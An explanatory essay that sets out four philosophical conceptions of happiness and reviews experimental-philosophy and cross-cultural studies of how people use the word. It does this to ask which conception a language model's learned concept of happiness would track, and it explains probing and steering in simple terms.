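# Which Conception of Happiness a Language Model's Learned Concept Tracks

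## What "happiness" can mean, and cases where the meanings separate

A large language model learns to use the word "happy" by training to continue a vast amount of human writing. English writers use the word for a person in a good mood and for a person content with how their life has turned out, and some use it for a life that goes well by standards the person living it may never feel or think about. A trained model can call a character in a story unhappy or advise a user on which of two jobs would make them happier. It is much less clear which feature of a person or a life the model's use of the word tracks, meaning which feature would change the model's answer if it alone changed.

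Which conception of happiness a model's concept tracks usually makes no practical difference, because people who feel good also tend to like their lives and to have a fair amount of what they want. It matters in the unusual cases where someone has some of these but not others, and it would matter much more if somebody built a system to produce as much "happiness" as possible. Few researchers have tested models on this directly, but philosophers have long argued over what "happiness" refers to, and psychologists have built instruments to measure several of the possibilities in people.

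### Four readings of the word

Four conceptions cover most of the ground, and each gives a different reading of the word "happiness".

On the pleasure reading, happiness is a favourable balance of good feeling over bad. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, an introduction to the philosophical debate, quotes the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all defining it along these lines. In Bentham's version, a person is happy if their total pleasure exceeds their total pain, with each pleasure and pain weighted by its intensity and duration. Pleasure here includes being pleased about something, such as one's motorcycle finally running, as well as bodily sensation.

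One complaint about hedonism is that it counts too many pleasures as happiness. A bite of a salted cracker is pleasant, but it seems odd to say that it makes anybody happier. Haybron's alternative, which he summarizes in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), is an emotional-state theory. On this theory, being happy consists substantially in dispositions, such as a propensity for a relaxed or cheerful mood. The two views can disagree about whether a person is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes someone in deep distress who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from tearful breakdowns when things go quiet. A hedonist might have to count her as happy, and an emotional-state theorist would not. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* points out, writers have seldom distinguished the two views,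 and researchers whose approach is called "hedonistic" normally study moods and emotions. For most purposes, both views fit under the pleasure reading.

On the life-satisfaction reading, happiness is a person's own favourable judgement of their life as a whole. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Wayne Sumner, requires both a judgement that, everything considered, one's life is going well and an accompanying feeling of fulfilment. Heathwood describes hedonism as bottom-up, because it builds a happy life out of its moments, and Sumner's view as top-down, because the person makes their life happy by their attitude to it. Much of the view's appeal is that it gives people a kind of authority over their own happiness.

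A dog has no view of its life as a whole, so it can't be satisfied with it, yet some dogs surely have happy lives, and so do some people who never evaluate theirs. When people do judge their lives, trivial events can sway their answers. Heathwood cites experiments by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which finding a dime on a copying machine raised people's reports of satisfaction with their entire lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that satisfaction depends on how good people think a life must be to be good enough. A cancer patient may be more satisfied after the diagnosis than before, because he has come to value gratitude, while believing that he is worse off.

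On the desire reading, happiness is getting what one wants. Immanuel Kant described it in roughly this way, as the condition of a rational being for whom everything goes according to wish and will. A desire is satisfied in this sense when what the person wants happens, even if they never feel satisfied or learn that it happened.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Heathwood gives the example of Audie, a thirsty hiker who badly wants to drink from a stream, does so, and is ill for weeks from a parasite in the water. She got what she wanted, but it harmed her. The usual solution is to count only informed desires, the ones she would have had if she had known all the facts. But a fully informed version of a person might love sea urchin and opera, and the actual person, who dislikes both, would not necessarily benefit from either. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, what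 counts is what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. Heathwood objects that the informed self might despise the uninformed one, and that stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the uninformed one makes the theory circular. He prefers to count all actual desires. On this view, quenching her thirst was in itself good for Audie, but the weeks of cramps frustrated far more of her desires.

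The flourishing reading goes back to Aristotle, whose word *eudaimonia* is often translated as "happiness". Being happy in this sense means living well by standards beyond feeling and wanting. Aristotelians base those standards on human nature and hold that a person flourishes by developing and exercising human capacities, above all reason and virtue. Objective-list theorists name the goods without relying on a theory of human nature. James Griffin's list has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. The philosopher Julia Annas argues that this reading is part of everyday thinking, using the example of parents, who want their children's lives to go well and would not settle for episodes of what she calls "smiley-face feeling".

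The flourishing reading and its rivals disagree mainly about whether something can be good for a person who gets nothing from it. Heathwood thinks it can't, and gives the example of Ira, a contented loner who dutifully kept up friendships through his twenties but never enjoyed or wanted them, and got nothing else out of them. It is hard to see what good they did him. The economist Amartya Sen offers an argument for the other side, about people in severe deprivation. They may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for more, and a measure of pleasure or satisfied desire will then understate how badly they are doing.

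### A state of mind, or a life that goes well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two philosophical literatures on happiness. One uses "happiness" for a state of mind, so calling a woman happy describes her in the way that calling her depressed does. The other uses it for well-being, which the encyclopedia's *Well-Being* entry defines as what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. Calling someone happy in this second sense is a value judgement. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact about Genghis Khan's psychology and still dispute whether he had a happy life, because one thinks what matters is getting what you want and the other thinks a life of evildoing is a poor one, whatever he thought of it.

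Suppose Ned is happy, and we then learn that his wife and friends secretly hate him. Most people can still call him happy, but they no longer infer that he is doing well.

Ned's case also shows why philosophers usually offer the desire and flourishing readings as theories of well-being. Two men could have the same thoughts and feelings from birth to death, though one has a loving wife and the other's wife only pretends to love him. If happiness is a state of mind, the two are equally happy, as the pleasure and life-satisfaction readings imply. The desire reading implies that they are not, because both want to be loved and only one is, and so does the flourishing reading, because only one has a real marriage. Derek Parfit's standard classification of theories of well-being accordingly includes desire fulfilment and objective lists alongside hedonism. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*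 sets out this classification before arguing against it.

"Usually" is the right word, because there are exceptions. Wayne Davis turned the desire approach into a theory of a mental state by replacing facts with beliefs. Take every proposition *p* that a person is thinking at the moment, and let *b*(*p*) be how strongly they believe it and *d*(*p*) how strongly they desire it. Then

happiness = Σ *b*(*p*) × *d*(*p*)

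On Davis's theory, if the deceived husband is 95 per cent sure that his wife loves him and wants it with strength 10, the thought adds 9.5 to his happiness, whether or not she does. The theory therefore agrees with the pleasure reading in cases of deception, and "desire reading" is better kept for the version in which the desire must actually be fulfilled. The facts can also matter on a life-satisfaction account. Sumner holds that satisfaction makes for well-being only when it is informed and autonomous, so on his view the deceived husband is happy but not thereby well off.

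For anyone studying a model this is an awkward complication. A model might apply "happy" according to how people feel and "better off" according to something else entirely, without any inconsistency. An experimenter who treats the two phrases as interchangeable will mix up the results. (Ordinary speakers seem to distinguish them as well, though not uniformly.)

### How researchers measure each one in people

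Psychologists interested in feeling use experience sampling to measure it as it happens. They prompt people at random times of day to rate how they feel, then add up the ratings themselves. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a questionnaire about emotions such as enthusiasm, pride, distress and fear, suits the emotional-state view better.

The psychologist Ed Diener's five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale is the influential measure of life satisfaction. Respondents rate their agreement with each item. Heathwood quotes two of the items, "I am satisfied with my life" and one about how close the respondent's life is to their ideal. The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries, uses a different question of the same general kind, the Cantril Ladder. The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* suggests that "World Life Satisfaction Report" would be a more accurate title.

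Economists infer desires from choices, assuming that people pick what they want, and often put a monetary value on the result. Choices are a fairly good guide to actual desires but a poor guide to informed ones, as Audie's choice of the water shows. They also give no evidence about desires that people never have to make a choice about. To measure flourishing, psychologists use eudaimonic questionnaires, which cover topics such as meaning, personal growth, autonomy, competence and relatedness. Many of these rely on self-reports, which limits them in the cases that matter most here. For example, a man who doesn't know that his wife is betraying him would presumably rate his marriage very highly.

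People with more good feeling and less bad feeling report higher life satisfaction on average, so feeling and satisfaction are easy to confuse. But the two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a 2025 draft paper, gives an invented example in which one participant scores 5 for positive feeling, 5 for negative feeling and 9 for life satisfaction, and another scores 8, 2 and 6. Subtracting negative from positive feeling gives a balance of 0 for the first and 6 for the second, so the second is happier by feeling and the first by satisfaction. The measures also differ in real survey data. In a large global sample described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, income correlated at 0.44 with people's evaluations of their lives, but at only 0.17 with positive feeling and −0.09 with negative feeling.

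Even when people judge only how an experience felt, their judgement can differ from what they felt at the time. Researchers asked patients to rate their pain during an unsedated colonoscopy and then to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings reflected the pain at its worst and in the final moments, but not how long the procedure lasted.

A simpler method is to ask people how happy they are and let them decide what the word means. But one respondent may be reporting a pleasant week and another a life they approve of, in which case they are answering different questions. Much of the text that models learn from probably has the same problem, and no researcher is there to ask everyday writers what they meant.

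### Cases that pull the readings apart

Heathwood finds out what a verdict depends on by using minimal pairs, which are two imagined cases that differ in only one respect. If the verdict changes between the two cases, it depends on that respect. Real lives rarely come in such pairs, so philosophers invent them. Several of the invented cases work as separating cases, which are descriptions of a person or situation for which the four readings lead to different verdicts.

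The most famous is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. It gives its users completely convincing experiences of any kind they would love, and Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life. Heathwood's variant is more useful here because it keeps the experiences the same. Kidnappers put Nora on the machine in her sleep, and it gives her the experiences she would have had anyway. She believes she is climbing Everest and playing board games with her friends, but she is doing neither. Her feelings and her opinion of her life are the same as they would have been. On the desire reading, she has lost something if she wanted to actually climb the mountain, while a volunteer who wanted only the experiences has lost nothing. Nora has also lost something if friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

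In two further cases, feeling and judgement don't match. One man enjoys nearly every day but, when asked, dismisses his life as a waste of time. A woman with a high-powered career judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, but she spends her days anxious, annoyed and exhausted. Another case is the spouse who is deceived but content, whose situation resembles Ned's. A final case is the cheerful wrongdoer. Heathwood uses the example of the serial killer Ted Bundy, supposing, though nobody can know, that he loved his life until his capture and would have endorsed it on reflection.

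Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never meets them again or hears of it. The simplest desire theory implies that Parfit's life has gone better because his desire was fulfilled, which he finds implausible. Some desire theorists respond by counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood instead requires that the person be aware of the outcome, or at least believe that it has happened.

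The table shows whether the person in each case counts as happy under each reading. For the desire reading, it uses the person's actual desires. The last row adapts Sen's example and assumes that the person really has come to terms with their circumstances.

| Case | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Desire | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora on the experience machine | Happy | Happy | Not happy, if she wanted the real things | Not happy |
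| Cheerful but dissatisfied man | Happy | Not happy | Open: depends on what he wants and has | Open: depends on what fills his life |
| Satisfied but gloomy woman | Not happy | Happy | Open: she has the career, but may also want peace of mind | Open: achievement counts for her, but other goods may be missing |
| Contentedly deceived spouse | Happy | Happy | Not happy, where love and fidelity are what they most want | Not happy |
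| Cheerful wrongdoer | Happy | Happy | Happy | Not happy, if virtue is required |
| Parfit, after the stranger's unheard-of recovery | No change | No change | Happier | No change |
| Person resigned to deprivation | Happy | Happy | Happy, since they want little | Not happy |

Some of these verdicts can be disputed. On an objective list that leaves out virtue, the wrongdoer's skill, autonomy and enjoyment would count toward well-being. Heathwood himself doubts that the deceptions make Nora or the deceived husband any worse off, though he grants that their lives lack dignity and love.

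The experience machine and the deceived spouse produce the same pattern, separating pleasure and life satisfaction from desire and flourishing. An experimenter who used only those two cases could not tell pleasure from life satisfaction, however many people or models took part. Adding a mismatch case, the wrongdoer, and the stranger would in principle be enough to tell all four conceptions apart. The wrongdoer is a risky choice for isolating flourishing, because someone might refuse to call him happy out of moral disgust. The person resigned to deprivation gives the same pattern of verdicts and has done nothing wrong. Wherever the table has "open", the story's writer has to settle the point in the text, or readers will fill it in themselves.

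### What a language model is, in brief

A model's use of "happy" comes from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal settings, often many billions of them, to make the token the writer used a little more probable. The model learns what it does about the word because that helps it predict what people write, and nobody gives it a definition of happiness at this stage.

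Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then reinforce the kinds of answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. This can change how the model talks about happiness. For example, raters may prefer advice that mentions meaning and relationships, so the assistant's stated view of a good life may not match how it learned to use the word "happiness" in pretraining.

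A language model computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token it processes and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's internal activity. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity, which is another list of the same length. They measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, activity of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (1, 0, 1) give 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. This measurement is a simple probe. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activity and observe how the output changes, which they call steering.

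One common way to find such a direction is to average the model's activity over texts where the concept is present and subtract the average over texts where it is absent. Characters in cheerful stories generally feel good, like their lives, get what they want and have friends, while characters in miserable stories lack most of that. A happiness direction found this way could therefore reflect any of these differences or a blend of them. Finding out which requires testing it on cases where a character has some of these things but not others.

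## What English speakers mean by "happy": good feeling or satisfaction with life

A language model learns the word "happy" from what people write, so it matters what those people mean by it. Philosophers usually consult their own intuitions about cases like Nora's or Ned's, but other speakers may not share those intuitions. Experimental philosophers present such cases to ordinary people as vignettes, short stories in which a character has one ingredient of happiness but lacks another.

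### Feeling good while disliking one's life

Unlike Nora's case, the vignettes in *Not More than a Feeling* (Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, 2022) separate the pleasure reading from the life-satisfaction reading. The main character, John, is a theoretical physicist who spends four years trying to prove some hypotheses about space-time. In one version he fails. He still feels good almost every day because he enjoys working on the problems, but the failure leaves him dissatisfied with his life. In the opposite version he is satisfied with his life but feels bad most of the time. In the other two versions his feelings and his satisfaction match.

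In the first study, 241 native English speakers each read one version and rated whether John was happy during the four years, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "absolutely". In a second study, Reuter and colleagues gave only the two mismatched versions to 402 new participants. The John who felt good but was dissatisfied got an average happiness rating of 5.14, and the John who felt bad but was satisfied got 3.23. The first study's statistics imply similar averages, of about 5.0 and 3.5.

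The table compares these answers with the predictions of three theories. The hybrid theory, which Reuter and colleagues credit to Sumner, requires both good feeling and satisfaction.

| John's four years | Pleasure theory | Life-satisfaction theory | Hybrid theory | Participants, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels good, satisfied | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Feels good, dissatisfied | Happy | Not happy | Not happy | Happy (5.14) |
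| Feels bad, satisfied | Not happy | Happy | Not happy | Not happy (3.23) |
| Feels bad, dissatisfied | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy |

The life-satisfaction theory gets both mismatched cases backwards. The hybrid theory is right about the satisfied but gloomy John, but it implies that the cheerful but dissatisfied John isn't happy either, and participants on average put him clearly above the midpoint of 4. Only the pleasure theory fits all four rows. (Reuter and colleagues didn't try to separate hedonism from the emotional-state view, so "pleasure theory" covers both here.)

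They conclude that feeling good most of the time is necessary and sufficient for people to call someone happy. However, the ratings do not show that satisfaction has no effect on this judgment.

 

Suppose each rating is a sum: a baseline, plus or minus *f* for good or bad feeling, plus or minus *s* for satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The two mismatched averages are then

baseline + *f* − *s* = 5.14

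baseline − *f* + *s* = 3.23

Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives *f* − *s* ≈ 0.96. Feeling therefore counts for more than satisfaction, but these two numbers don't determine *s*. In the first study, participants rated the cheerful John significantly happier when he was also satisfied, and the gloomy John significantly less happy when he was also dissatisfied, which suggests that *s* is above zero. Reuter and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that any story mixing good and bad news may draw ratings toward the middle. Their results are evidence against a concept that requires satisfaction, but not against one that gives it a little weight.

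In the first study, 17.6 per cent of the participants who read a mismatched version answered as the life-satisfaction theory predicts. Nine of the 81 people who read about the cheerful but dissatisfied John rated him below the midpoint, and 19 of the 78 who read about the satisfied but gloomy John rated him above it. Satisfaction therefore outweighed bad feeling about twice as often as dissatisfaction outweighed good feeling. Each person rated only one version, so the data can't show whether this minority has a different concept of happiness or just interpreted the story differently.

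A further experiment with 140 participants used a story about a marriage. John has always wanted to travel the world with his wife Sarah, move to the country and develop their shared hobbies, and they have done all of this. He is satisfied with his life, but his daily life with Sarah gives him little pleasure and he feels bad almost every day. His average rating was 3.43, against 4.44 for a John who felt good but was dissatisfied. The pattern is the same, but the gap is about half as wide. The wording may be part of the reason, because a question about whether someone was happy during a four-year period can lead readers to add up his days, while the marriage question was just whether John is happy.

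The marriage story also bears on the desire reading, although Reuter and colleagues did not set out to test it. Participants tended not to call this John happy even though he has what he wanted, and they called the cheerful physicist happy even though he did not get what he wanted. Unless both men most wanted to feel good, people's use of "happy" in these cases did not match whether the men got what they wanted.

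### Inferring satisfaction from good feeling

Many participants misremembered or overrode what they had read about John's satisfaction. In the first study, 32.1 per cent of those who read that the cheerful John was dissatisfied with his life answered that he was satisfied, and 28.8 per cent of those who read that the gloomy John was satisfied answered that he was dissatisfied. Only 12.4 per cent got the question about his feelings wrong. In the second study, participants rated John's satisfaction from 1 to 7. They gave him an average of 4.26 when the vignette explicitly described him as satisfied, and only slightly less, 3.86, when it explicitly described him as dissatisfied.

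Reuter and colleagues considered two explanations. On what they call the typicality hypothesis, readers judge from John's good mood that he is happy, and then assume that he is satisfied because happy people typically are. On the direct causation hypothesis, readers infer from his good mood that he is satisfied, without first judging whether he is happy.

The second study tested these explanations by varying the order of the questions. If the typicality hypothesis is right, people should make fewer mistakes about satisfaction before they are asked about happiness. Question order made no significant difference, which Reuter and colleagues take to favour direct causation. This evidence is fairly thin, because the effect of question order for the cheerful John was close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.072), and readers may well judge someone's happiness before they are asked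 about it. In a further analysis of only the people who answered the happiness question first, happiness ratings mediated part of the effect on satisfaction ratings when the vignette mentioned satisfaction before feeling, but not when it mentioned feeling first.

Whichever explanation is right, the effect of feeling on perceived satisfaction complicates the main result, because a reader who believes that the cheerful John is satisfied is no longer judging a case in which feeling and satisfaction differ. Reuter and colleagues checked for this by excluding everyone in the first study who had answered a factual question incorrectly, and the two happiness averages stayed on opposite sides of the midpoint. An experimenter who gives such vignettes to a language model has the same reason to ask it about satisfaction as well as happiness.

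### Where the "two thirds" figure comes from

Feeling and satisfaction are both states of mind, and John's story doesn't test whether anything outside the mind matters. On that question, the Happier Lives Institute reports that two thirds of people consider happiness an emotional state, and that in one third of cases the word means the same as "well-being".

*Happiness and well-being: Is it all in your head?* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports a series of studies on how far people's judgements depend on a character's psychological condition and how far on external conditions, such as a betrayal the character knows nothing about. The studies tested several expressions, including "happy", "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life". For all of them, judgements depended far more on psychological conditions than on external ones. For about two thirds of participants, external conditions made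 no difference to whether they judged the character happy.

Two thirds is therefore a share of participants, and the share of uses of "happy" in ordinary writing that refer to a state of mind could be different. The other participants gave external conditions some weight, but they may still have cared mostly about how the character felt, so "happy" and "well off" need not be synonyms for them. The figure also doesn't distinguish emotion from life satisfaction, because someone who equates happiness with life satisfaction would equally disregard a betrayal that the character never discovers. The evidence for feeling over satisfaction comes from the case of John and his space-time problems.

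The choice of expression substantially affected the results. "Doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" were all more sensitive to external conditions than "happy" was. Haybron had found something similar in earlier, less formal surveys. The blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) describes one about a man who believes that everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. Participants judged that he was happy but did not have well-being. The same post mentions a study by Sven Nyholm that varied a character's moral conduct and pointed the other way. Haybron adds in his own summary, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, that "happy life" is closer to well-being than "happy" is. A writer who calls someone happy may therefore be making a different claim from one who says that he had a happy life.

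### What people say happiness is

People can apply a word consistently without being able to define it, so their definitions are a separate kind of evidence. In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (2016), Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues asked 2,799 urban adults aged 30 to 60, "What is happiness for you?" The participants lived in 12 countries, including the United States, New Zealand, India, Brazil and Norway. Many named parts of their lives, most often family and other relationships. Among those who described a psychological condition, the most common answer was inner harmony, a category that covers inner peace, balance, acceptance and contentment.

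These answers are harder to sort into the four readings than the ratings of John. Inner peace is a feeling, or at least a mood, but acceptance seems closer to a judgement about one's life. Relationships could be part of happiness itself, as in the flourishing reading, or just a cause of feeling good. Delle Fave and colleagues note that earlier researchers often asked people what makes them happy and then reported the answers as definitions. Even when asked to define happiness, a participant who answers "my family" may be naming a cause.

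People who take "happy" to mean good feeling can still differ in which feelings they have in mind. In studies that Delle Fave and colleagues review, North Americans more often identified happiness with high-arousal (intense) feelings such as excitement and enthusiasm, while East Asians preferred calm ones such as serenity. Usage also seems to vary with age, as younger Americans tend to use "happiness" alongside "excitement", and older ones alongside words for peaceful feelings.

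### Luck, and the word's history

English speakers once used "happiness" to mean good luck as well as a feeling. *Concepts of happiness across time and cultures* (Oishi, Graham and colleagues, 2013) compared editions of Webster's unabridged dictionary from 1850 onwards. All the early editions list good luck or good fortune as a meaning, and the 1961 edition marks that meaning as archaic.

Oishi and colleagues describe this as inner feeling replacing luck, but the entries they reproduce show a less simple change. In 1850, the first definition already mentions agreeable sensations and gratified desires, and good luck comes second. Good luck doesn't come first until 1894. If the editors put older senses first, good luck's position may reflect its age more than how often people used it.

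Speeches give better evidence of actual use. Oishi and colleagues had two people code every "happy" and "happiness" in American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010. Early presidents used the words more often than later ones, and more often to mean fortunate or prosperous, as when James Madison spoke in 1812 of the "happy condition of our country". This use dropped steeply around 1920. In American books, "happy nation" was 2.82 times as frequent as "happy person" before 1920 and 0.18 times as frequent afterward. The book counts are indirect evidence, since they show a shift from describing groups to describing individuals, which is not necessarily a shift in meaning from luck to feeling.

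In 2003 George W. Bush said that seniors "happy with the current Medicare system" should be able to keep their coverage. Oishi and colleagues use this as a modern example of "happy" referring to a feeling. But the preposition "with" can change the meaning. Being happy with an insurance plan is closer to being satisfied with it, and a person can be happy with their coverage while feeling miserable. The life-satisfaction reading doesn't quite fit either, because the satisfaction is with one thing and not with a whole life.

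### Near-equivalents in other languages

The luck sense is still common elsewhere. Oishi and colleagues asked collaborators in 30 nations for the closest local word to "happiness" and its definition in an authoritative dictionary. Luck or fortune appeared in the definitions from 24 nations, all except the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. Definitions differed even between countries that share a language. Luck appeared in the Australian entries but not the American ones, and in the Guatemalan entries but not the Spanish ones. Oishi and colleagues attributed this to local history and culture, though with so few dictionaries per country it could also reflect the habits of particular editors.

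Several entries combine readings that philosophers keep apart. The definitions below are condensed from the translations that Oishi and colleagues collected.

| Language | Word | Main senses in the dictionary | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | *lykke* | Destiny; luck; good living conditions; deep and lasting enjoyment | None at first, then pleasure |
| Mandarin | *xingfu* | A life or circumstances that bring ease of mind, or that turn out as one wishes | Desire, with some pleasure |
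| Mandarin | *kuaile* | Excited or relaxing, of a mood, a life or a facial expression | Pleasure |
| Turkish | *mutluluk* | Pleasure from having attained all one's longings, completely and lastingly | Pleasure and desire together |
| Italian | *felice* | Having every wish fulfilled, in perfect serenity; blessed or lucky | Desire and pleasure together |
| Swahili | *furaha* | Being jovial; being satisfied | Pleasure, then satisfaction |

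A translator's choice of word for "happy" can determine whether it means a good feeling or satisfaction with life. In Brazil, one collaborator picked *alegria*, which is mostly about joy and contentment, and another picked the local form of *felicidade*, whose definition includes luck and success. An English writer can leave open whether "happy" describes a life or a mood, but a Mandarin translator has to choose between *xingfu* for a life and *kuaile* for a mood.

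Languages also differ in how much it takes to count as happy. Oishi and colleagues summarize the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that English speakers use "happy" far more freely than speakers of Polish, Russian, German or French use their nearest equivalents, which refer to something rare. An English speaker can be "quite happy" to do a small favour, but a French speaker would say *volontiers* ("gladly") rather than *heureux*. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* reports that some critics of international surveys have suggested that the English may report more happiness than Poles simply because of this difference. The dictionary study offers some support for the worry that differences in meaning affect reported happiness. Nations with luck-based definitions reported less happiness (a correlation of −0.41), though a correlation across 29 nations can't show that the word's meaning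 was the cause.

### What a multilingual training text would contain

If a model is trained on text from many languages and periods, its training data would include all of these uses. In current English fiction and conversation, "happy" would often describe a feeling, but it would also appear in polite formulas such as "happy to help", where it describes very little. Older American speeches and books would also use the word for nations and fortunate circumstances. In other languages, the nearest equivalents would be associated with luck and with wishes coming true, and sometimes several words would cover the meanings of "happy".

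Delle Fave and colleagues observe that social scientists mostly use "happiness" to mean life satisfaction, or a combination of satisfaction and positive emotion. Journal articles, and news stories about the countries that top the World Happiness Report, would therefore make the life-satisfaction meaning more common in the training text than we would expect from ordinary speakers' judgements about John.

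None of these studies counted how often each sense occurs in training text. Judgements about vignettes show what people say about unusual cases, but most writing about happy people involves no such case. Writers also presumably make the same inference as Reuter and colleagues' participants, and describe cheerful people as satisfied without checking. If so, feeling and satisfaction would go together even more closely in training text than in life, and a model would have few examples from which to learn the difference.

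## Whether being a good person is part of being happy

Nothing in the stories about John suggested that he was a bad person. A cheerful wrongdoer is harder to classify, because only the flourishing reading gives a reason to deny that he is happy. If ordinary speakers deny it, then their use of "happy" depends partly on whether the person is good, and a model that learned ordinary usage would have a concept closer to the flourishing reading.

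In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues contrast two views on whether being happy requires being good. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks it makes sense to say "After a day spent killing his parents, Frank was happy". The philosopher Philippa Foot denies that a Nazi commandant who enjoys and is satisfied with his work in a death camp can really be happy. Psychologists generally define happiness as Gilbert does, and many philosophers have assumed that everyone else does too. Phillips and several groups of co-authors tested that assumption, and their results seem at first to favour Foot's view.

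### "Happy" but not "unhappy"

In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011), Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe gave participants a story about Maria. In one version she is a caring person with a good family life, friendships and projects. In the other she is vapid, has no real friends and cares only about parties and status. Some participants read that Maria enjoys her days, and rated whether she is happy. Others read that she feels terrible all the time and thinks her life a failure, and rated whether she is unhappy. The kind of life she led had a highly significant effect on ratings of "happy", but its effect on ratings of "unhappy" was nowhere near significant. The researchers concluded that "unhappy" describes only a state of mind, while calling someone happy partly involves evaluating them.

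The result may reflect the flourishing reading in general rather than virtue in particular, because the shallow Maria lacks friendship and worthwhile goals but isn't obviously immoral. Also, everyone who rated "unhappy" had read about a miserable Maria, and everyone who rated "happy" had read about a cheerful one, so her mood could explain the contrast just as well as the choice of word. One of the 2017 experiments gives the mood explanation some support. When Phillips and colleagues varied characters' morals and moods separately, morality affected ratings of cheerful characters much more (*d* = 0.69) than ratings of miserable ones (*d* = 0.25, not significant). Here *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

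Phillips and colleagues found a similar contrast between love and lust. Participants were more willing to say that a woman loved her boyfriend if he was kind than if he was cruel, but the boyfriend's qualities, including his looks, made no significant difference to whether they said she lusted after him. They also compared "values" with "thinks good", using passages found through Google. Two raters judged that the writer agreed that x was good in 93 per cent of the passages of the form "he values x", but in only 40 per cent of those of the form "he thinks x is good".

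This last comparison is the most relevant to language models because it concerns what people write rather than how they answer a questionnaire. Writers' own evaluations affect which of two similar words they choose, and a model could learn that pattern. Phillips and colleagues did not run the same count for "happy".

### Good feelings that one ought to have

In *The Good in Happiness* (2014), Phillips, Nyholm and Liao propose that people ordinarily understand happiness as having positive states of mind when one ought to have them. On this theory, a virtuous but miserable person is not happy, because happiness still requires feeling good. A cheerful wrongdoer is not happy either, because he ought not to feel as he does.

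In the first experiment, 182 undergraduates read about a doctor named Richard, who either treats war victims for the Red Cross or carries out executions and painful experiments in a Nazi death camp. In both versions, he sometimes gets pleasure from the work, just as often finds it upsetting, and feels a strong sense of fulfilment when he thinks about it. Participants rated his happiness from 1 to 7, with averages of 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi doctor. However, two men with such different jobs might well have different inner lives, and readers could have assumed differences that the descriptions didn't mention.

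The next experiment avoids that problem by giving everybody the same story. In the story, Bruce, a gay man from a religious home, has started dating Andrew. He occasionally feels guilty but doesn't want to change anything about his life. Among the 71 students who took part, those who considered Bruce's lifestyle immoral rated his happiness 3.83 on average, and those who didn't rated it 5.02. Judgements of immorality correlated with ratings of happiness (−0.42) but not significantly with ratings of distress (0.17).

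With only 71 people, a correlation of 0.17 is too uncertain to show that disapproval and perceived distress are unrelated. Critics could also propose a feeling that the experimenters didn't measure, such as dissatisfaction or ennui. Phillips and colleagues anticipate this objection and call testing one feeling after another "unbearably tiresome". They instead cite the Maria experiment, arguing that if readers thought the shallow Maria secretly felt worse, they should also have rated her as more unhappy. That argument is reasonable, but it has the same problem as the experiment, in which the two groups read about different moods.

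### The five studies of 2017

*True Happiness* contains the most thorough case for a moral component in the concept of happiness. In all five studies, Phillips and colleagues told participants that the main character often feels good, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with life, though the fourth and fifth also included conditions without this description. They also tried to rule out explanations other than the concept itself.

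Study 1 used a good and a bad version of a nurse, a school janitor and an uncle. In both versions, the nurse, Sarah, works at a children's hospital, feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In the good version, this is because she gives the sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears, and in the bad version, because she poisons them with vitamins containing pesticide. The janitor either helps disabled students or steals from lockers to buy alcohol, and the uncle either reads to his niece at night or sexually abuses her.

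Of the 593 participants, about half were academics recruited through professional mailing lists. Some participants read one version and rated their agreement that the character "is happy". Phillips and colleagues excluded anyone who denied that the character felt good, rarely felt bad, or was satisfied. Among the rest, the good agents averaged 6.34 and the bad agents 5.44 across all three stories (*d* = 0.66). Other participants read both versions, which made it obvious that only the morality differed, and their averages were 6.48 and 5.63. Expertise made no significant difference, so ignorance of the scientific definition can't explain the result. *Is that all there is to happiness?*, a poster by Phillips, Mott and colleagues on the same experiment, reports an effect of 0.68 for non-researchers, 0.52 for researchers and 0.87 for experts on happiness.

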